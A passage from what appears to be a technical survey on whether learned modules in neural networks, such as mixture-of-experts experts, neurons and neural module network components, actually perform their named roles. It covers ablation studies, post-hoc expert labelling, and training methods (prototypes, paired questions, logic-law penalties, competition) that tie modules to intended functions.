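Assigning roles alone did not make the explanations more faithful, and both gaps were smaller than in the plain model. Combining roles with decorrelation did best, but the results are averages over only three runs, and the combination's two gaps had standard deviations of 11.44 and 10.44. Its advantage over the plain model in sufficiency could easily be noise. The benefit of decorrelation doesn't depend on roles, since it also raised the gaps of a different mixture of experts with no assigned roles, from 20.24 to 28.97 and from 19.71 to 27.01.

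The faithfulness scores here concern which parts of the input affect the prediction, so they would be the same if the experts had exchanged names. A separate experiment comes closer to testing the names. The researchers generated data in which the label depended on one known type of information and measured how much weight the router gave the matching expert. With four experts, an even split would give each 25% of the weight.

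| What the label depends on | Weight on the matching expert, roles only | With decorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| First data source only | 30.7% | 41.6% |
| Second data source only | 22.2% | 33.0% |
| Combination of both (synergy) | 16.1% | 27.0% |
| Information in both (redundancy) | 26.2% | 39.6% |

With role losses alone, the synergy expert received less than an even share of the weight on the data it was intended for. Decorrelation helped in every case, but the matching expert never received as much as half.

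### Labels given after training

Researchers looking for roles that nobody had assigned first checked whether experts specialized in broad subjects. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that the model's router sent scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts to its experts in very similar proportions. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts perform tasks much narrower than a subject. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another continues chemical names. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B deals with Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

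To find such roles, they selected the 20 passages in which an expert's weighted output, gᵢEᵢ(x), was largest at some token. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote a one-sentence label from these passages and the words that the expert made more likely. In a separate call, the model received only the label and judged which of 20 new passages fitted it. Half of these strongly activated the expert, and the other half activated other experts in the same layer. Most labels achieved an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. Answering "yes" every time would give 0.67, which makes 0.8 less impressive. The scores also show only that the labels describe when an expert is active.

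Herbst and colleagues tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written from their labels. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert for idioms should become active at "the" and make "room" more likely. They estimated how much each expert in the layer directly contributed to the target word. In most cases, the labelled expert was the largest contributor or among the top eight. The top eight is a lenient standard because only eight experts are active at a time. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert out 80% of the time, but choosing eight of the 64 experts at random would leave it out 87.5% of the time. The evidence for the labels is the contrast with sentences written for the labelled expert, where the router consistently chose it.

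This test did not remove any experts, so it does not show that the model needs them for these tasks. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative summaries and checking them by ablation.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses a different method and also supports the idea that experts specialize in roles narrower than whole subjects. It breaks down a layer's activity into interpretable features and calculates what share of each feature comes from each expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, most pairs of experts had almost no dominant features in common, and about half of each expert's dominant features were unique to it.

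### Removing families of experts from Command A+

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) counted a group of experts as having a role only if it mattered for one language or ability and much less for the others. They tested Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters that uses eight of 128 experts for each token, plus one expert that is always active. For each of three languages and three abilities, they chose the 16 experts that the router favoured most on that kind of text compared with other text. They fixed these six groups in advance, then blocked the router from choosing each group in turn, so that other experts took its place.

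The researchers measured damage as the increase in the model's loss, in nats, the unit used when loss is calculated with natural logarithms. An increase of one nat means the probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.7. A family counted as modular if removing it did more damage to its own kind of text than removing 16 random experts did, and if the damage to any other language (for a language family) or any other ability (for an ability family) was at most a third of the damage to its own. Under the strict version of the rule, both conditions had to hold even at the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals.

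| Family | Damage to its own text, in nats (95% interval) | Threshold from random experts | Worst damage elsewhere | Passes the simple rule | Passes the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Yes, by 0.002 | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No | No |
| Maths | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Yes | No |
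| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | No, by 0.009 | No |
| General reasoning | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | – | No | No |

Only the Arabic family passed the strict rule, and it passed again when the researchers ran the model without numerical compression. The results for other families depended on the measurement. Spanish looked selective on one collection of texts but not on another. Removing the maths family reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on 25 maths problems and by 11 on 80 general reasoning questions, but these samples are too small to give precise figures. Removing the code family did not measurably change accuracy on 60 programming problems, but it made the model much worse at predicting the text of such problems.

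Salomone and colleagues conclude that apparent modularity "mostly dissolves". That conclusion is fair for Chinese and general reasoning, but less so for maths. In the table, the maths family's worst damage to any other kind of text is about a fifth of its damage to maths text. The family failed the strict rule because the uncertainty was too large to establish selectivity, but that doesn't show that selectivity is absent.

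The researchers' definition of a family may also have made roles harder to find. They identify each family by 16 expert numbers (the Spanish and Arabic families share 30 and 86, for example) and describe blocking the experts with those numbers in every layer. But expert 30 in one layer is a different network from expert 30 in the next, and there is no reason for them to have the same role. If each family consists of the same numbers in every layer, it probably mixes relevant experts with irrelevant ones. The researchers checked their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where it found the separate language and task experts that earlier work had reported. However, the result they give compares routing patterns, so it does not show that the removal test can detect a modular family of abilities.

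### Removing most of a layer's active experts

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked whether removing an expert changes the prediction of the next token, and whether routing statistics indicate which experts matter. They did not assign or test labels. In OLMoE, they removed the experts with the highest weights at one token in one layer, leaving all other layers intact. They did this at 500 positions in Wikipedia text for each combination of layer and number of experts removed. The table gives the average increase in loss, in nats, with layers numbered from 0 to 15.

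| Active experts removed (of 8) | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In the early and middle layers tested, OLMoE barely needed seven of its eight active experts on average. The last layer was much more sensitive to losing them. In OLMoE and two other models, none of four common statistics, such as how often the router chooses an expert, reliably predicted which active experts mattered more at a given token.

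These results seem to conflict with the labels that Herbst and colleagues found in the same model, but averages can hide narrow roles. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets would hardly matter for most words on Wikipedia. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven experts from layer 9, the median increase in loss was only 0.012 nats, but for one token in twenty it was at least 0.709, which roughly halves the probability of the correct token. An expert's special role may matter for some of these tokens. Removing a labelled expert and comparing the damage on text that fits its label with that on other text would test this. Until then, the labels are better evidence of when experts are active than of what the model depends on them for.

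### Domain-specific neurons in dense models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found much clearer divisions by looking at individual neurons in six dense models, which have 24 to 123 billion parameters and no separate experts. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

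Each task consists of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, the researchers estimated how much the model's answer to one problem would change if the neuron behaved as it does for the other. They did this by multiplying the difference in the neuron's activity between the two problems by the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. On average, these sets overlapped by 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

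They then replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with those neurons' activity on the alternative problems and tested the model on every other task. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 points on tasks from the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks from other domains.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Accuracy lost in the same domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
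| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The pattern held in all six models. In GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, only the broad division between language and everything else appeared. This difference makes it less likely that similar vocabulary within each domain produced the whole result. But even two tasks from the same domain had mostly different top neurons (12.9% overlap), so a domain is a loose grouping of neurons rather than a single part that performs one operation.

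### How neurons can be modular when experts are not

Neurons can specialise even if each expert contains a mix of specialities. If a layer had four experts, each with ten neurons for arithmetic and ten for social reasoning, disabling the 40 arithmetic neurons would damage only arithmetic, but removing any one expert would damage both abilities. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) explores this possibility by looking for domain-specialised neurons both within and across experts.

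Experts can also receive different tokens and still have overlapping effects. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) compared a standard mixture of experts with a new design on an artificial task with known hidden causes. In both models, the router chose experts according to the cause. Standard experts write their results into the same output coordinates, whereas the new design gives each expert its own coordinates. The two models were equally accurate, but removing one expert's contribution affected a wider range of causes in the standard model. Specialised routing is therefore weak evidence that an expert's effect is equally specialised.

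The studies also interpret similar results differently. Han and colleagues put maths and code in one domain because both rely on the same network in the human brain, so they count neurons that serve both as evidence for modularity. Salomone and colleagues treat maths and code as separate abilities and count experts that serve both as evidence against it. Their test uses the largest loss outside each family, while Han and colleagues report the average. Under a one-third rule, the physical reasoning neurons would fail if any other domain lost more than 5.3 points, and the average loss in other domains is already 4.1.

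The interventions also differ in scale. Han and colleagues disrupted 0.1% of the neurons, while Salomone and colleagues blocked 16 of 128 experts, or 12.5%. Their results don't directly contradict each other, especially since one study tested dense models and the other a mixture of experts. To compare the interventions directly, researchers could find the neurons for maths in a single mixture-of-experts model, disable them wherever they are, and then remove the experts that contain most of them. If only the first intervention damaged maths selectively, it would be reasonable to name the neurons after maths, but not the experts.

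## Ways of holding modules to their named roles

Designers who want modules to match their names have to add something to end-task training. They can supply some correct intermediate answers, make related examples agree on a shared step, penalise a module for breaking the laws its operation should obey, or make parts of the network compete for inputs. Each method still allows some kinds of repurposing.

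### Labels for a handful of examples

Training a module on correct intermediate answers is the most direct way to specify its function. Supervising module outputs on DROP and pre-training on NLVR2 both made modules more faithful, but someone has to provide the correct answers. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tried to use very few of these answers to train the rule-based models in which reasoning shortcuts arise.

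Their network turns each image into a vector z. The average vector of a concept's labelled images is its prototype, m, and the probability that a new image shows concept c depends on how close z is to each prototype:

`p(c) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖z − mₖ‖²)`

The sum runs over concepts that exclude one another, such as the ten digits. Training still minimises the loss on the final labels, but the prototypes change how that loss corrects the network. In the paper's example, the input is a picture of a dog, and the rules state that dogs and cats are mammals, ducks are birds and sharks are fish. The corrections for "dog", "cat", "duck" and "shark" have sizes of about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005, while in an ordinary network all four are about 1. Training therefore mostly adjusts the predictions for concepts that the picture already resembles, which makes it harder for the model to satisfy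 the rules by calling the dog a shark.

The researchers tested this on three tasks. In the first, the model learns from the sums of two handwritten digits, but training includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, which leaves 49 shortcuts. They labelled one image of each digit. The second task is about patterns of coloured shapes, and they labelled nine shapes. For the third, which uses driving scenes, they labelled 126 scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts each, or 2,646 values in all. These are the results for DeepProbLog, a standard system of this type, with concept F1 averaged equally over the concepts:

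| Task | Training | Concept F1 | Accuracy of final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | No concept labels | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| | Pre-training on the labelled images | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| | Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Coloured shapes | No concept labels | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| | Pre-training on the labelled images | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| | Prototypes | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Driving | No concept labels | 0.08 | 0.77 |
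| | Pre-training on the labelled images | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| | Prototypes | 0.16 | 0.63 |

Pre-training used the same labelled images as the prototypes, plus altered copies of them in the first two tasks. On the shapes, it recognised concepts nearly as well as the prototypes did, so most of the prototypes' gain there came from the labels. On the digits, the prototypes themselves made a large difference.

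The driving result is much weaker. Concept F1 doubled, but only to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and accuracy on the driving decisions fell by 14 points. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one label per concept can exclude as many shortcuts as labelling every example, but the proof assumes that images of the same concept form a separate cluster. The driving data probably violate this assumption. The dataset marks a pedestrian only if the pedestrian is the reason for stopping, so two similar pictures of people crossing a road can have different labels.

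Prototypes also do little for concepts that have no labelled example. On the coloured shapes, leaving one concept unlabelled reduced concept F1 from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving two unlabelled reduced it to 0.42. The model can still confuse the unlabelled concepts with each other wherever the rules allow it.

### Two questions that share a step

One can also constrain a module without knowing its correct output. "How many field goals were scored?" and "Who kicked the longest field goal?" both begin with `find[field goal]`, so if they refer to the same passage, `find` should return the same words for both. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) found in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* that a module network trained on DROP violated this constraint. For questions about the longest or shortest field goal, `find` selected that one directly, although the program included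 a separate module for choosing it.

To discourage this, the researchers penalise disagreement between the two outputs. If p and q are the probabilities that `find` assigns to the words of the passage in the two questions, the penalty is

`KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)`, where `KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)`

The penalty is zero only if the outputs are identical. Suppose there are three field goals, and `find` gives each a third of its probability in the counting question, but in the other question gives 98% to the longest and 1% to each of the other two. The penalty is then about 3.0.

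The second question in each pair doesn't need an answer, so the researchers could make up questions. They used templates to create partners such as "What were the field goals?" for 10,882 of the 18,299 training questions. They also found 7,018 pairs already in the data and had a language model write 2,632 more questions. The method needs programs to show which steps two questions share, but it doesn't need labels for module outputs.

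| Measure | Without pairs | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 70.3 | 73.5 |
| Answer F1, new programs with complex arithmetic | 29.5 | 47.2 |
| Answer F1, new programs that filter before taking a maximum or minimum | 55.6 | 62.3 |
| Cross-entropy of module outputs, overall (lower is better) | 46.3 | 13.0 |
| `find` | 14.3 | 4.4 |
| `filter` | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| `find-num`, `find-date` | 30.6 | 8.3 |
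| `project` (the module called `relocate` in other work) | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Almost every module became more faithful, and answers improved as well. The model even did slightly better than MTMSN, a non-modular model that scored 72.8. (The overall cross-entropy is higher than that of any module listed, so the researchers probably aggregated it differently from the earlier DROP scores, and the two should not be compared.)

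### Agreement on a wrong output

Two outputs can satisfy a penalty on disagreement even when both are wrong. Gupta and colleagues saw this when they trained only on questions about maxima, minima and counts. With pairs for all three types, F1 on the counting questions rose from 36.2 to 58.8, and the cross-entropy of the module outputs fell from 110.4 to 25.9. With pairs for only the maximum and counting questions, the cross-entropy was still 99.2. The researchers explain that `find` could satisfy the penalty by returning the longest field goal for both the original question and its made-up partner.

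The same reasoning applies to negation. Suppose `find` always spreads its probability over the words it should leave out. In a passage of n words, it could replace each correct probability pᵢ with (1 − pᵢ)/(n − 1), and the results would still add up to 1. If the correct outputs for two questions are identical, the negated outputs are too, so the penalty is zero. The penalty rules out a `find` that negates its output for only one of the two questions, but it cannot alone rule out one that negates every output, just as sharing one reader between two digits did not prevent the reader from reversing both.

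Something else in training has to break the symmetry. The question "What were the field goals?" could do this because its answer is the output of `find` itself, but the made-up questions came without answers. Providing correct answers to a few of them would penalise a negated `find` directly. The trained model probably did not have a negated `find`, since its cross-entropy score, which compares the output of `find` with the correct words, improved greatly.

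### Laws for a NOT module

Some operations obey laws that hold for any data. For example, negating a statement twice gives back the original, so a learned NOT module can be constrained to satisfy NOT(NOT(x)) = x even without labels for its outputs. This constraint is not enough on its own, because a module that returns its input unchanged also satisfies it.

With only two truth values, a module can compute four possible functions:

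| What the module does | NOT NOT x = x | NOT TRUE = FALSE |
|---|---|---|
| Returns its input | Satisfied | Violated |
| Swaps TRUE and FALSE | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Always returns TRUE | Violated | Violated |
| Always returns FALSE | Violated | Satisfied |

Only the two laws together identify negation.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Logic Networks*, turned such laws into training penalties. Their model represents each variable by a vector and evaluates logical expressions with learned AND, OR and NOT modules. A fixed random vector stands for TRUE, and the model judges an expression to be true if its final vector points in a similar direction. The penalty for double negation is

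`Σ (1 − Sim(NOT(NOT(w)), w))`

where w runs over the variables and expressions in the training data, and Sim measures how closely two vectors' directions match, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The rule NOT TRUE = FALSE cannot exclude the idle module in this design, because the model computes FALSE as NOT(TRUE) instead of giving it a separate vector. The equation therefore always holds, and an idle module would make FALSE the same as TRUE. To exclude the idle module, Shi and colleagues add the penalty `Σ Sim(NOT(w), w)`, which also covers the TRUE vector. The penalty is near its maximum for an idle module and lowest when NOT reverses a vector's direction. Reversing the direction twice restores the original, so a single module can minimize this penalty and still satisfy the double-negation constraint.

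They added eight more penalties for AND and OR, such as one for the law w AND FALSE = FALSE. With 1,000 variables and 5,000 expressions, the penalties raised accuracy on new expressions from 90.6% to 97.2%. With 20,000 variables and 50,000 expressions, they raised it from 84.0% to 88.3%. These figures measure accuracy on whole expressions, so they do not show how reliably the NOT module negates its input.

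Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *HAKE*, did test the trained modules. Their system recognises human activities in pictures from simpler facts, such as whether a hand is holding something. The rules that connect facts to activities need only NOT and OR. A further network, J, estimates the probability that a vector represents something true, and the penalty for each law is the squared difference between its two sides. For negation this is

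`(J(NOT(x)) − (1 − J(x)))²`

The total loss is the error in recognising activities plus 0.2 times the sum of the penalties. The laws also include x OR x = x, which determines the output of OR for two equal truth values, and x OR NOT x = TRUE, which determines it for two different ones. If a model obeyed all the laws exactly, they would therefore fully determine its outputs for inputs that are clearly true or false.

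The modules obeyed the laws only approximately. On vectors from the test data, double negation held 94.3% of the time. OR was right in at least 98.7% of cases when one or both inputs were true, but a module that always returned TRUE would get all of these right. FALSE OR FALSE is a more informative test, and OR got it right only 79.5% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the modules are biased towards TRUE and fail on expressions with several layers. Their ablation experiments varied the rules and the word features but never removed the laws, so the contribution of the laws is unknown.

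Even if a module satisfied its laws perfectly, that would not make the rest of the model faithful. In the XOR task, the logic after the digit reader was correct by construction, and the reader still learned to reverse its digits. There is also no comparable law for `find[dogs]`, because no equation about sets determines which boxes contain dogs.

### Competition between groups of neurons

Instead of specifying what each module should do, designers can require only that modules do different things. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divide a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons. For each image, only the group with the strongest activity passes on its output. A softmax also converts the groups' activity into probabilities q, and training minimises

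`classification loss + 0.1 · (average of H(q) − H(average of q))`

where H is entropy, which is 0 if one group has all the probability and log K if K groups share it equally. The first average rewards a clear choice for each image, and the second term rewards using all the groups across a batch of images. With four groups, the expression in brackets is 0 if one group gets every image, and also if every image activates all the groups equally. It reaches its minimum, −log 4 or about −1.39, when each image clearly activates one group and all the groups get equal shares.

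On photographs from 100 classes, a network with four groups in its second hidden layer scored 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between the winning group and the class rose from 0.04 to 0.65 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

The evidence from disabling groups is more mixed. In the second hidden layer, disabling a group lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that mostly used it and by 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0. But the same test on an ordinary network, divided into arbitrary groups, gave a gap of 10.6. Competition made a clear difference only in the third hidden layer, where the gap was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network.

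Competition produces specialists but doesn't determine which name fits which specialist. Four roles can be assigned to four groups in 24 ways, and the loss is the same for all of them. Rossigneux and Haroun write that their initial division of the layer "does not assign any semantic role". If one group ends up handling dogs, researchers discover this afterwards, as they do with experts in language models. The network may also divide the work in a way the designer never considered. If someone had named two competing modules `find` and `filter` in advance, this loss would not make either one perform the function it was named for.

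Labels for a few concepts can help hold modules to their named roles. On the digit sums, Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tested labeling every 4 and 9, and adding an entropy term, which is usually meant to make a network spread its readings over all the digits. For DeepProbLog, concept F1 was 0.01 with either method alone and 0.96 with both. One explanation is that the entropy term kept the network from giving different digits the same reading, the labels fixed two of the digits, and the sums then determined the rest. With both methods, F1 was 0.98 in a second system but only 0.31 in a third.

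### What strict roles cost

Holding modules to their roles can make the model worse at its task. The designer's division of work may not be the best one, and a flexible module can use information that the program ignores, as the most flexible `count` design did on NLVR2. Shi and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they gave the logical laws too much weight, and they attribute this to the laws restricting what the model can express. Rossigneux and Haroun argue that an earlier method, which penalises connections between groups, damages accuracy, but in their comparison it lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points on the 100 classes of photographs and caused no measurable loss on another dataset.

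The constraint's effect on accuracy can depend on which layers it applies to. In the first hidden layer, competition reduced accuracy by 3.0 points according to the paper's text, or 1.6 according to its table. When the researchers applied it to the second and third layers together, accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 58.1% without it, though this was a single run. They suggest that early features are still too general to divide between specialists.

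Another objection is that strict roles remove the point of learning. If designers can state exactly what a module should compute, they could write it by hand. This is a good argument when the inputs are plain truth values or probabilities. A hand-written OR would get FALSE OR FALSE right every time, whereas the learned one in HAKE got it wrong in about a fifth of cases. The learned version can, however, work with vectors that contain more than a truth value. The argument is much weaker for `find`, because nobody can write down a formula for recognising dogs or field goals. Telling the model that two questions refer to the same field goals doesn't tell it which words describe them, so it still has to learn that.

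There is also good evidence that faithful modules need not be less accurate. Paired questions improved answer F1 by 3.2 points while making most modules more faithful, and supervising module outputs on DROP did not reduce answer F1. On CLEVR, the penalty that cleaned up the attention masks lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. In all these cases, the program described steps that the task required, and the added signal was mostly consistent with them. The large loss on the driving scenes came with noisy labels and concepts that often cannot be judged from a single picture. Designers should therefore check whether the roles and the labels are right before concluding that strict roles reduce accuracy too much.
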